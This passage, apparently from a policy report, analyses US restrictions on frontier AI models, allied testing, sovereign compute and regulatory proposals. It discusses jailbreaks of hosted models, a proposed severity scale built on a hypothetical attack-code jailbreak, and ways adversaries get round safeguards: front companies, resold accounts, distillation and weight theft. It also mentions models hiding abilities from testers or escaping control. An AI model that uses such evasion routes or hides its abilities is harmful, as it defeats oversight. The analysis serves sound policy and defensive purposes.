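The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The American absence matters most for allied access, because the Call does not commit Washington to let its companies share models. If the administration repeated its September request, Anthropic and OpenAI could comply and argue that a test their own government opposed was not "appropriate". Google is one of the three developers of the strongest models, so the signatories do not include all three.

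### Leaks and accidents

The strongest argument against sharing is that each added partner is another route for leaks. A tester that never holds the weights cannot leak the model, but it handles other secrets that an attacker would want. In 2025, government testers had internal security information and data about how the classifiers worked. Testers' files also become more dangerous as the testers become more effective. AISI's notes on its progress towards a universal jailbreak, for example, would help a foreign intelligence agency finish developing one.

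AISI's July incident shows that a well-meaning ally can cause harm through a mistake in a test, even when nobody has stolen a model. The institute ran a model without its usual cyber safeguards on systems connected to the internet, and learned of the problem when its security team saw data leaving. Every additional body that runs models without safeguards has to contain them properly. The remedy is a common standard for test systems. AISI has since stopped giving models internet access as standard practice in its cyber tests.

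Supporters can reply that excluding allies would not stop spies from attacking the developers. Butcher reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly AISI's chief scientist, told the *Guardian* that the AI companies' security is too weak to stop a hostile state from taking their models. If he is right, a spy who wants the weights would do better to attack the developer than a British institute that does not have them. This weakens the argument that sharing could leak the weights, but the testers' notes could still leak. That risk should be compared with the risk at the American organisations that receive the same model. An extra partner always adds some risk, but AISI's findings on Fable and Mythos suggest that a specialised testing body offers more in return than most partners do.

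Partners also have to trust Anthropic with their own secrets. The company keeps customer data for 30 days, for Mythos as well as Fable, partly because the records help it notice if someone has stolen a partner's account. But if ENISA used Mythos to search a European government's network for flaws, an American company would hold a record of what the model found. Anthropic says it logs every time its staff look at the data and deletes nearly all of it after the 30 days. An ally with sensitive networks may still have reason to use the shared model only for tests and keep its most important defensive work on a model it runs itself.

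## The case for building independent national capability

Supporters of independent capability think a state isn't secure if its defence or essential public services depend on AI that another government can withdraw overnight. They don't think a place on a list of trusted partners is enough, because the government that keeps the list can change it.

### Who makes the argument

Some British politicians held this view before the June order. In a Commons debate in March 2026, Martin Wrigley, a Liberal Democrat MP, suggested defining sovereign technology as "something that a foreign power could not switch off" (Parallel Parliament, *Tuesday 10th March 2026*, 2026). He cited the International Criminal Court's loss of Microsoft systems, though Microsoft denies that it stopped serving the court. Just Security reported that Nick Clegg, a former deputy prime minister, had criticised a technology deal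 with the United States because he thought Britain would lose "good people and good ideas".

British ministers were less worried at first. In February the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, answered a parliamentary question about the merits of a "Sovereign Frontier Lab" by saying that the government's approach was to ensure that Britain "can access the best global models" (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). In April the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, went a little further. *Rebuilding Britain for the new world* (Kendall, 2026) rejected self-sufficiency and defined sovereignty as having fewer dependencies and more leverage. The UK government's *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI* described a plan to be so important in a few areas "that we can never be cut out". Six weeks later, Britain and everyone else lost access to Fable and Mythos.

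On 9 July Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, told MPs that the order had proved there was "actually a kill switch". She added that the technology secretary had told the committee a day earlier that she would like Britain to have its own frontier models, chips and computing power (Beyond the Vote, *Science, innovation and technology Committee*, 2026). In Computer Weekly, Onwurah warned that leverage "may not be sufficient".

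Politicians and executives elsewhere reacted similarly. Rieger and Soltys reported that Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, called the order a "massive wake-up call", though his company stands to gain if customers agree. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology sovereignty, called large-scale computing power "a strategic necessity for Europe". Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) describes how middle powers, the advanced economies that rank behind the United States and China, had taken American technology for granted and now see that access to it may be less stable than they had hoped.

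### Four levels of independence

A state can seek different degrees of independence, each much more expensive than the last. It can run open-weight models on computers inside its borders, own those computers, train models close to the frontier, or match the best American companies.

#### Running open-weight models at home

A state with its own copy of an open-weight model could go on using it after an order like the one issued on 12 June. It can also keep sensitive questions on its own network.

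Running a large model is cheap by the standards of the field. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte at one byte per parameter, which is roughly the combined memory of eight recent AI chips. At an assumed rent of $3 per chip per hour, eight chips cost about $210,000 a year. A government department could afford one such set, though a busy national service would need many, plus engineers to maintain them.

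A state that runs models developed abroad still depends on foreign developers for the next one. In SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government's AI Sovereignty Plan*, Alwin Magimay of PA Consulting said that businesses can do a lot with open models and domestic hosting. But if foreign companies control the most capable models, he said, "you may have operational sovereignty, but not strategic sovereignty."

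#### Owning the computers

Most of the AI computing capacity in Britain is outside British control. The Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026) estimates that Britain hosts about 4% of the world's AI computing capacity but has sovereign control over only about 0.1%. Foreign cloud companies run the rest through a control plane, the software that starts and stops machines and assigns them to customers. Amro Awad, one of the researchers, warned that servers in British data centres "could become unusable" if those companies or their governments restricted access.

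A state that owns and operates its computers removes this risk, and can also run its open-weight models on them in a crisis. But it still has to buy chips, and the best ones are American designs. A foreign government cannot easily disable chips that are already installed, but it can refuse a licence for replacements. The computers are also expensive. Britain has budgeted £750 million for one national AI supercomputer, and each of the EU's planned "gigafactories", data centres with at least 100,000 advanced chips, works out at about €4.3 billion.

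#### Training near-frontier models

If the Chinese laboratories that publish the best open-weight models stopped doing so, a country without its own developer would have only the last versions released. A domestic developer can build a successor. It also knows what went into the training, so the state has less reason to fear hidden faults than it would with a foreign model.

The cost of a near-frontier laboratory is harder to estimate because developers rarely publish their costs. The computers alone might cost as much as one gigafactory. The 2024 accounts of DeepMind's British company give a rough idea of the other expenses. The company spent £1.1 billion that year on research and development for the rest of the Google group, and its low electricity use suggests that this figure includes little of the cost of computing. A near-frontier laboratory therefore probably needs billions of pounds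 at the start and a large budget every year, because its models go out of date.

#### Matching the frontier

Only a state whose own laboratories match the best American ones would lose nothing when the US government restricts access to a model. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* forecasts that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle will spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, much of it on AI infrastructure. That is an average of more than $140 billion each, and a rival state would have to keep spending as the companies did.

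Money does not guarantee success either. Alphabet, Google's parent, is one of those five companies, yet its Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed three release dates by August. Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, reported that Google's best available model then ranked behind models from several American companies and one or two Chinese companies. Google was back among the leaders by December, but a government starting from nothing would not have Google's chips, data and staff.

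### What governments are spending

The table sets the main British and European programmes against the American companies' spending.

| Programme | Amount | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Britain's Sovereign AI fund | £500 million | Launched April 2026 |
| Britain's AI Hardware Plan | £1.1 billion | Announced June 2026, with a supercomputer due in 2030 |
| Britain's new general supercomputer in Edinburgh | £750 million | Separate from the Hardware Plan |
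| Seven EU gigafactories | About €30 billion, mostly private | Bidding opened July 2026 |
| Capital spending by five American companies | More than $700 billion | 2026 alone |

The three British programmes total about £2.35 billion ($3.2 billion), the amount each of the five companies spends, on average, in a little over eight days.

#### Britain

Most of the Hardware Plan's money is for the £750 million AI supercomputer. According to the UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI*, £400 million of this will buy new kinds of chip. That includes £150 million committed in advance for chips that run finished models, which British start-ups can compete to supply. Another £120 million will help companies develop and test new designs. If this works, Britain could own AI computers that depend less on American chips, though probably not before the 2030s.

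Ministers announced the plan on 8 June, four days before the American order, so they were not responding to it. Later press coverage described a £1.1 billion "AI sovereignty plan" that followed the MPs' warning in July. This appears to be the same money, since the total and the £750 million supercomputer are the same.

The Sovereign AI fund buys stakes in young companies and can give them up to a million hours of chip time, enough to run 114 chips for a year. It says it usually invests between £1 million and £10 million. It has backed Ineffable Intelligence, founded by David Silver, one of the main architects of DeepMind. In November it invested in Fractile, a chip designer based in Bristol and London, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026). The government also plans to be an early customer through its *£100 million competition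 to back British AI companies to fix public services*. These are sensible ways to help small firms grow, but none is large enough to train the British frontier model that the technology secretary said she wanted.

#### The European Union

The EU's seven planned AI gigafactories would more than double the computing power of its 19 existing AI data centres. McNeil (2026), in *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*, reports that the Commission is offering €10 billion of public money and hopes to attract another €20 billion from private investors. However, Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories' in a €30bn bid*, counts only about €1 billion as committed and notes that the chips are still American.

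Even if investors supply every euro, the total for the gigafactories is about a quarter of what the five American companies each spend in a year, on average. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen put the cost of technological sovereignty in general at €500 billion or more, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026). The gigafactories would cover at most 6% of that.

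Europe's best-known developer, Mistral, runs one of the largest AI data centres in the EU at its Paris campus, according to McNeil. A French ministry that used Mistral's models on Mistral's machines would be much less exposed to an order from the US government than one that used Claude, but it would have a weaker model.

#### South Korea

The South Korean government has set a more precise goal than Britain or the EU. In August 2025 its science ministry chose five teams, led by Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research, to build national models with at least 95% of the performance of the leading foreign models. It planned to drop teams in stages and concentrate its support on the best. The 95% figure depends heavily on the choice of test, however, and the last few per cent may include the abilities that lead governments to restrict a model.

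### Google DeepMind and British control

Britain has one of the world's leading AI laboratories, DeepMind in London, but Alphabet owns it. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for £400 million. A Bloomberg columnist wrote that the price included "the right to run it as it pleases" (*London's DeepMind loss leaves a very bitter taste*, ThePrint, 2026).

What a government can do with such a laboratory depends on ownership, location and legal reach. The owner chooses the laboratory's managers and its work. The courts and police of the country where it is located can reach its people and machines directly. Legal reach is a government's power to give a company orders that it cannot ignore without serious consequences, wherever the work is done. The United States has this power over Google because the company has its headquarters and much of its property there.

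The accounts of DeepMind's British company show how little of the laboratory Britain could bring under its control. The company's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024 describes a business that sells research to other Alphabet companies, which paid it £1,325 million that year. Other Alphabet companies also employ its workforce directly, and Google LLC, its American intermediate parent, has promised to provide the money it needs to pay its debts.

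The computers that train Gemini are apparently elsewhere too. The British company used 7.4 million kilowatt-hours of energy in 2024, an average of about 840 kilowatts. A data centre with 100,000 AI chips would need over a hundred times as much power. If British ministers took over the London offices, they would gain office equipment, and many of the staff could move to another Alphabet company.

The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025) gives AISI "priority technical access" to frontier models for 36 months. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's British co-founder, signed it, but the party to the agreement is Google LLC of Mountain View, California. The memorandum is voluntary and not legally binding, so Britain could not sue if Google followed an American request to withhold a model.

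In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become chairman. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who works in Mountain View, took over daily operations and reports to Google's chief executive. Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that power was moving to California. Google disputed this and said that Hassabis and much of the leadership would stay in London. The change matters for jobs and for the laboratory's culture, but Britain had already lost legal control of the laboratory in 2014.

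The British government could try to prevent a similar sale today under the National Security and Investment Act, which took effect after DeepMind was sold. BCLP's *UK investment screening* says that for more than four years the Act has required companies to notify the government of certain deals. DeepMind still helps Britain indirectly, because people who trained there can start British companies, as Silver did. But they can also leave for Google's American competitors. Nolan reports that John Jumper and two colleagues who worked on the protein-structure system AlphaFold, all based in London, recently joined Anthropic.

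### Building jointly with other middle powers

No middle power can match American spending alone, so several groups have proposed that these countries pool their money. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Popa-Fabre, Prud'homme and colleagues, 2025) argues that a partnership of such countries could produce frontier models. The Oxford researchers suggested a consortium of Britain, Canada, France, Japan and South Korea, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus. According to the Centre for Future Generations' *Frontier AI initiative*, France, Germany and the European Commission planned a smaller venture for early 2026, a non-profit called the European Frontier AI Initiative.

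According to the Paris Peace Forum's summary of the blueprint, partners could share more than €20 billion of European computing, built or planned. Frontier training costs are still within their reach, according to the summary, "but the window is closing". The summary also lists 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as coming from or working in countries other than the United States and China. That figure is less encouraging than it looks, because it includes people who have left those countries for the United States, such as a Canadian who works at OpenAI in San Francisco. The consortium would have to persuade many of them to come home for less than American companies pay.

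#### Who would pay

A consortium could copy CERN, whose members contribute roughly in proportion to their national income. If the five countries in the Oxford proposal instead split the cost equally, a project the size of the EU's gigafactory programme would cost each of them €6 billion, which is plausible for rich states alarmed by a cut-off. Matching the average American company's spending would cost each of them $28 billion a year, about 20 times the whole of Britain's Hardware Plan.

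The consortium would therefore probably settle behind the frontier. Brookings similarly argues that no coalition can approach American spending "dollar for dollar", and that middle powers should concentrate on critical and regulated uses, where control and reliability matter more than cost.

#### Who would host, and who could cut off whom

A joint project could replace dependence on Washington with dependence on a partner. If the only copy of the model ran in France, the French government could restrict Britain's access during a dispute, or forbid Britain from using the model in a war France opposed. The project could avoid this by giving every member a full copy of the weights and requiring each to keep enough chips at home to run the model. A member that fell out with the others could then keep using the current model, though it would lose access to the next one.

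But keeping five copies in five countries would give thieves more targets, and every government would have to trust the others' security. Members would also need to agree on whether to sell the model abroad and which safeguards to build in. CERN and Airbus avoid much of this trouble because CERN publishes its results and Airbus sells aircraft that its owners don't need to keep secret.

The American government could still interfere by restricting the supply of chips. A consortium that bought 100,000 of them would need American suppliers, and perhaps American licences, unless it waited for British or other designs to mature. Some possible members make equipment and components that the American chip industry needs, so Washington would have a reason to hesitate.

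### The nuclear precedent

Britain has lost access to an American technology before, and got it back after building its own. During the Second World War, British scientists worked on the American atomic bomb under an agreement between the two governments. In 1946 Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, often called the McMahon Act, which stopped the United States from sharing nuclear secrets with other countries, including Britain. In 1947 the British government decided to build its own bomb. It tested an atomic bomb off the coast of Australia in October 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in 1957. In July 1958 Congress changed the law, and the two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement, under which they still share nuclear weapons designs and materials.

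The amended law is evidence for the view that capability earns access. It allowed the fullest exchanges only with an ally that had already made "substantial progress" in developing atomic weapons, and only Britain then met that test. By 1958 Britain had worked out many of the secrets itself, so the Americans gave away less by sharing and could learn something in return. The Soviet Union's launch of the Sputnik satellite in October 1957 also made the US government keener to pool scientific work with allies, so the British bomb was not the only reason for the change.

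Britain's nuclear weapons programme is a less encouraging precedent for independence. After 1958 Britain adopted American warhead designs, and from the 1960s it bought American missiles for its submarines. Having its own programme gave Britain a better relationship with the United States as a supplier, but Britain then relied more on American supply.

The nuclear comparison works badly for a commercial product, mainly because the timescales differ. The first British bomb came seven years after the American one and was still a formidable weapon, whereas a language model from seven years ago could barely write a coherent page. Britain's exclusion from nuclear secrets lasted 12 years, while access to Fable returned after 19 days, even though Britain had no model of its own to bargain with. Anthropic wanted its foreign customers back and negotiated for them. In 1946 no company was selling atomic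 bombs to Britain, so none argued in Washington for British access.

The precedent fits the restricted models better, because governments decide who gets access to them partly on security grounds, and an ally with a strong testing body or its own model has more to offer in exchange. The ally would still need results within a year or two for this to be useful.

### Whether a lagging model is good enough

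A government could spend billions on a national model and find that its civil servants prefer an American one that is better and cheaper. British companies would face the same choice. Key (2026), in *What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain*, warned that firms building on American models would be a step behind if blocks on access became frequent. Relying on a domestic model that trails the frontier would also leave them behind. If ministers forced public bodies to use it, those bodies would fall behind even while American models were still available to them.

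Supporters reply that most work does not need the best model. GOV.UK Chat, for example, was still using Claude Sonnet 4 in October 2025, when Anthropic already sold a newer version. A hospital that summarises letters or a council that sorts complaints could probably switch to a model a few months behind the frontier and notice little difference, if it had tested the replacement in advance. But firms have rarely stress-tested their dependence on a few providers, according to Chris Newton-Smith, chief executive of the compliance company IO, who is quoted in SC Media UK's *What US AI Restrictions Mean For UK Security Leaders*.

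This reply is convincing for ordinary services, but it is a stronger argument for the cheaper levels of independence. Open-weight models already trail the best closed ones by only some months, so a state that owns enough computers and keeps a tested open model ready gets most of the protection without training its own. Training a national model then mainly protects against foreign developers no longer publishing good open models. That risk is real, but a state can more easily justify paying for a national model as one of five partners than alone.

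A lagging model is least adequate for cyber defence, the use that prompted the American restrictions. If an attacker has a model that finds flaws the defender's model misses, the defender learns of those flaws only after the attack. Britain would still want access to the best American models for cyber defence, even if it owned every computer in its public services.

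## The case for open sale under published rules

Even a state with its own computers and models would probably still buy some American ones, so it also has an interest in the terms of sale. The fourth position in the dispute is that American companies should be free to sell their models worldwide by default, and that the government should be able to block a model only under a rule it had announced in advance. The rule would state which dangers justify blocking, who decides, and how a company can appeal.

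Two groups hold this position for different reasons. One wants American AI exported as widely as possible, so that other countries build on it and depend on it. The other accepts that the government will sometimes have to block a model, but wants it to follow a lawful process. The AI Diffusion Rule of 2025 shows how they differ. It was a published rule, the form the second group wants, but the Trump administration, which promotes exports, abandoned it as a burden on American companies.

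### The programme to promote American exports

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on exporting the American AI "technology stack", meaning everything a customer needs to run AI, from chips to applications. The Commerce Department launched the American AI Exports Program under that order on 21 October. According to Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*, its stated aims are to advance American leadership and make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries.

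Companies apply as a consortium with a package that covers hardware, data, models, cybersecurity and applications for particular industries. If the department approves a package, American officials offer it to foreign buyers from what the programme's official website calls a "menu". The consortium may also get referrals for federal financing and priority in export licence reviews, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). A chipmaker, a cloud company and a model developer could together offer a foreign health ministry a complete system, with American diplomats helping to sell it.

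In *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026), William Kimmitt, the U.S. under secretary for international trade, said that American leadership "depends on our ability to export our AI to allies around the world". A country that buys American AI helps to fund American research. Once it has trained its staff on American products and connected its records to them, it will find it expensive to leave, and this dependence worries British MPs.

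The U.S. Department of Commerce accepted proposals from 1 April to 30 June 2026 and received 78, according to its *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion* (2026). On 6 July it still had to review them. Nearly a year after Trump's order, the programme had attracted plenty of interest from American companies, but the number of applications is not evidence that any foreign customer has bought a package.

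The order against Fable and Mythos came in the last three weeks of the application period. One part of the Commerce Department was inviting companies to export American models while another, BIS, was forbidding foreigners to use two of the best. A consortium that had built its package around Fable could not have supplied the model to a foreign buyer until the controls ended. Priority in licence reviews would shorten the wait but would not stop BIS from suddenly requiring a licence.

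### What companies and security experts want

Anthropic belongs to the second group. When the controls ended, it called for rules "codified in strong regulation and applied equally across frontier model developers". It argued that government involvement in releases needs a "durable, transparent process", so that people who defend computer systems can be certain of access to powerful models.

The company has also drafted a bill. Politico obtained the confidential draft in October, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises Politico's report. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped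 its developer's control.

Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would examine the models. They would have to report any such risk within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. No other department, agency or official could suspend a model's development, release or internal use.

This is a high bar. A model could meet it before hurting anyone, but officials would have to persuade a judge that harm on that scale was imminent. If Anthropic has described Amazon's jailbreak accurately, officials could not have done so in June. The company has a commercial interest in such a bar, since the June order stopped it selling its newest product. The draft would also override some state laws on disclosure and testing, which would presumably make compliance cheaper.

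The draft would let developers pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. TechCrunch, as quoted by Bot Mutiny, doubted that this condition would keep the money from influencing the evaluation. An evaluator paid a fixed fee still has a reason to please a client who might hire it again.

OpenAI published a blueprint for federal regulation on 2 June, ten days before the order against its rival. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) explains that the blueprint would require CAISI to test models before release but would not let it block their release. OpenAI would benefit too, because a test without a veto might delay a product but could not keep it off the market. A large company can also afford compulsory testing more easily than a small competitor can.

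OpenAI soon accepted more government control than its blueprint proposed when it limited GPT-5.6 to approved American partners at the government's request. Anthropic later restricted Mythos 5.1 in a similar way. Both companies want legal limits on the government's power to block models, but both have accepted informal restrictions while no such limits exist.

According to eWeek's *Fable 5 Shutdown Sparks Clash Between Anthropic, Washington, and Cybersecurity Experts* (2026), the security professionals who wrote to the government in June thought it dangerous to take a good tool from defenders while America's adversaries were advancing quickly. They also pointed out that the jailbreak worked on other models. This is a strong argument for a general rule, because a rule against that fault would have forced officials to restrict several companies' products or none. Many of the signatories probably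 use such models in their own businesses, so they too had something to gain.

Just Security suggested that the Commerce Department publish guidance on the threat it saw in Fable, how to remove that threat, and how likely other models were to face similar restrictions. It added that unless the government was willing to consider broader safety regulation, the department might be able to use only private, one-off orders. A company that opposes all regulation may therefore have less certainty than one that accepts some.

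### A scale for jailbreaks

A published rule must distinguish serious jailbreaks from trivial ones. Anthropic complained in June that governments had no agreed standard for when to act. The common scale it began drafting with other companies could provide one.

The scale has four criteria. Capability gain is what the jailbreak adds to existing tools, including weaker AI models, and breadth is the number of different attacks it makes possible. Ease of use depends on how much skill and how many attempts an attacker needs. Discoverability is low if the technique requires specialist knowledge and high if it is already online.

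Suppose each criterion is scored from 0 to 3, and a published rule lets the government suspend a model if a jailbreak scores at least 9 in total and at least 2 for capability gain. If the total is 5 to 8, the developer must report the jailbreak and fix it within a week, but can keep selling the model. These numbers are invented, since Anthropic's proposal of 30 June set no legal threshold.

Suppose a researcher in Leeds finds on a Monday that she can get a model to write working attack code for one manufacturer's water pumps, which no other tool can do. She needs dozens of attempts and a lot of specialist knowledge, and she tells only the developer. On Thursday, somebody else posts online a simpler version of the method that works the first time.

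| Criterion | Monday | Thursday |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 3 | 3 |
| Breadth | 1 | 1 |
| Ease of use | 1 | 3 |
| Discoverability | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 5 | 10 |

On Monday the developer has a week to repair the fault, and its customers keep their service. On Thursday the government can suspend the model. The developer knows the reason and that the suspension must end once a repair brings the score below 9. A hospital that uses the model can read the same rule on Monday and prepare a substitute.

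Officials acting by private letter could cut off foreign users immediately, days later or not at all, without explaining why. The developer would have to guess which fix would satisfy them. Officials could also use the letter to single out foreigners, whereas none of the four criteria depends on the user's nationality.

The minimum for capability gain prevents a misleading result. A famous trick that works on the first attempt would score 6 on ease of use and discoverability alone, even if it revealed nothing a search engine could not find. Amazon's jailbreak would probably have scored low on capability gain. When Anthropic gave the same task to weaker models, many of them, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the flaws that Fable had found. Every model Anthropic tested, including the older Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one piece of attack code. Blocking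 Fable therefore did not deprive foreign attackers of that ability.

But Anthropic ran those tests itself and had two products to get back on sale. Developers have a reason to score jailbreaks of their own models low, while a competitor such as Amazon has a reason to score them high. A government that used the scale as a legal threshold would need CAISI or another independent body to do the scoring.

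The scale also has no criterion for how much damage an attack could do. The jailbreak in Leeds gets only 1 for breadth because it works on one manufacturer's pumps, but those pumps might supply several cities. Anthropic evidently takes damage into account, since it puts a jailbreak that someone is using to devastate a power grid or banking system in the most severe class, but a public rule would have to define how damage affects the classification.

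### The three proposals in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals to regulate frontier models, none of which had become law. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July with two more sponsors from each party, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Trahan has since revised it, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. Democratic Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican.

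*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three bills. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models. The table combines the paper's comparison with details from the July text of the FRONTIER Act.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
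| Who can block | Commerce Secretary, by emergency order (July text) | The government, by refusing approval | Commerce Secretary |
| On what test | Imminent catastrophic risk (July text) | A model needs approval before release | Government safety standards, or unacceptable danger |

The MONITOR Act is furthest from open sale, because a company would need permission before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. That would still be an improvement for the second group, since companies would have a statute to read and cite in court.

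The SAFE AI Act draft is the strictest on development. It would let CAISI limit how fast a model's abilities grow and require human oversight of AI research. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Sara Jacobs's office, promises due process for companies and describes "targeted emergency authority" over models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

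The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is closest to the second group's ideal. It requires the department to make its regulations through ordinary public notice and comment. Its definition of catastrophic risk uses the same figures as Anthropic's draft: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Help with a cyberweapon counts only if it is "not publicly available". This condition is similar to the capability-gain criterion, and Anthropic could have used it to argue that Amazon's jailbreak did not qualify.

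The independent organisations would need a licence from the department. Policy Gradients traces the idea to a 2023 proposal by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark, in which private regulators compete to meet goals set by the government. Policy Gradients predicts that competition will drive out slow, incompetent or expensive regulators. Competition could also favour lenient ones, so the department's power to revoke a licence matters.

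#### Foreign users and allied testers

Hashim and colleagues mention no provision on foreign users or allied testers in any of the three proposals, and Jacobs's office mentions none in its summary of the SAFE AI outline. The definitions in the July text of the FRONTIER Act do bear on both. A company "deploys" a model when it makes it available to others in "interstate or foreign commerce", so a sale to a British hospital counts as deployment, just as a sale to one in Ohio does.

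The definition of deployment excludes access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model, so a rule that applied only to deployment would not stop Anthropic from giving AISI a model to test. But the exclusion gives AISI no right to the model, and it would not prevent another request like the one in September. An independent testing organisation, as defined, doesn't have to be American, though the department could add that condition when it writes the licensing rules.

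A new law would also have to address the export powers that Lutnick used in June. Anthropic's draft bars other officials from suspending a model, but a government lawyer could argue that a licence requirement like Lutnick's is not a suspension. Unless Congress limited the export powers or specified which law prevails, BIS could still send a private letter about a model that had passed every test in the new statute.

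The executive branch has acted without waiting for Congress. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December.

### Emergencies and secret evidence

Officials can reasonably reply that threats may develop faster than rules. The July text of the FRONTIER Act gives the department 180 days after enactment to write its first regulations, and most of the SAFE AI Act draft would not take effect for 18 months. A threshold based on last year's models could miss a new kind of danger, such as a model that hides its abilities from testers.

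The evidence may also be secret. Suppose an American spy learns that a foreign army is using a model to plan an attack on a power grid. If the government has to publish its evidence before it can act, it may expose the spy and prompt the army to switch to another model.

A published rule can still cover such cases if it includes an emergency power with quick review afterwards. The rule might let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model at once for 14 days, but require the Secretary to give the company written reasons and put the secret evidence in a separate file. A judge with access to that file would then decide within a few days whether the order met the published test. American judges already examine secret evidence in closed hearings when they approve surveillance of suspected foreign agents. Officials would have to justify the suspension again to extend it.

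A 14-day limit would have expired on June 26, the day Lutnick let American institutions back onto Mythos 5. He would then have had to explain to a judge why foreigners should stay shut out. No court ruled on the order before the government lifted it, so the review would have to be much faster than an ordinary lawsuit.

Two of the proposals already include an emergency power. Orders under the July version of the FRONTIER Act could restrict a developer's internal use of a model as well as its sales, according to *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*. Under the SAFE AI Act draft, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. Anthropic's draft would instead require a judge's approval before a suspension, which would protect the company better but might take days when officials need to act sooner.

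Review also has limits. Judges often defer to officials on national security, as the appeals court did when it accepted the Pentagon's fears about Claude. A judge might also struggle to assess a jailbreak without technical advice. CAISI could provide that advice only if it were free to disagree with the Commerce Secretary, who oversees it. A 14-day suspension would still cut off foreign customers without warning, so a hospital in Manchester would need a tested substitute even under a well-drafted law.

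## Does withholding a model keep its abilities from adversaries?

A government gains little by blocking a model if its adversaries can soon get the same ability elsewhere. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that a Chinese open-weight model matched Mythos 5 on three simulated company networks. Its developer, Moonshot, published the weights on 4 November 2026, 148 days after Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to its first vetted users. Withholding a model therefore mostly delays the spread of its abilities, and some adversaries have quicker options than waiting for an open-weight equivalent.

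### How an ability spreads

An adversary's simplest route to a model's abilities is licensed use. The customer gets the model with the public safeguards on, and the developer can check the requests and close the account. A ban on foreign customers targets this route, but a foreign intelligence agency could get round it by setting up a front company in the United States.

Other users buy access from someone who has already passed the developer's checks. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reports that underground marketplaces sell jailbroken models, custom models and AI-powered hacking services. A nationality rule does little to stop the resale of accounts, because the seller may be American or may have stolen an American customer's login. The developer is more likely to catch resold accounts by looking for unusual use, such as one account sending requests from many places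 at once.

An attacker who has an account may also try a jailbreak. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model immune to jailbreaks, but the developer of a hosted model can block a known one for every user at once. Users of an open-weight model may not need a jailbreak. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the model that matched Mythos 5, did not refuse any of AISI's cyber tasks.

Rival developers can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means training their own models on its answers. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, accused Moonshot of doing this with Anthropic's models. The outlet suggests that copying may explain why Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K3, was weak at writing cyberattacks. Anthropic's safeguards block many answers about attacks, so a copier would have few such answers to train on. If this is right, general programming skill is easier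 to copy than hacking skill, and good safeguards hinder copying as well as misuse.

Anyone who steals a model's weights gets its full ability immediately, with no monitoring. Barring foreign customers does not prevent the theft, because the thief attacks the developer's own computers, which hold the weights whether or not the model is on sale.

Other developers can reach the same ability through their own research. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* gives the Chinese company Z.ai's results for its open-weight model GLM-5.3. The model scored 84.5% on a test of finding software flaws, compared with 83.8% for Mythos 5. It was much weaker than Mythos 5 at turning flaws into attacks, scoring 54.4% to 78% on one test and completing 130 tasks to 247 on another. Outsiders can rarely tell how much of such a result comes from copying rather than a company's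 own work.

American limits on who can use a model cannot stop Chinese research, though limits on chips may slow it. The Chinese lab Z.ai chose to hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks in August while it tested and strengthened its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The US government had no comparable way to delay their release.

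### The tests on Amazon's jailbreak

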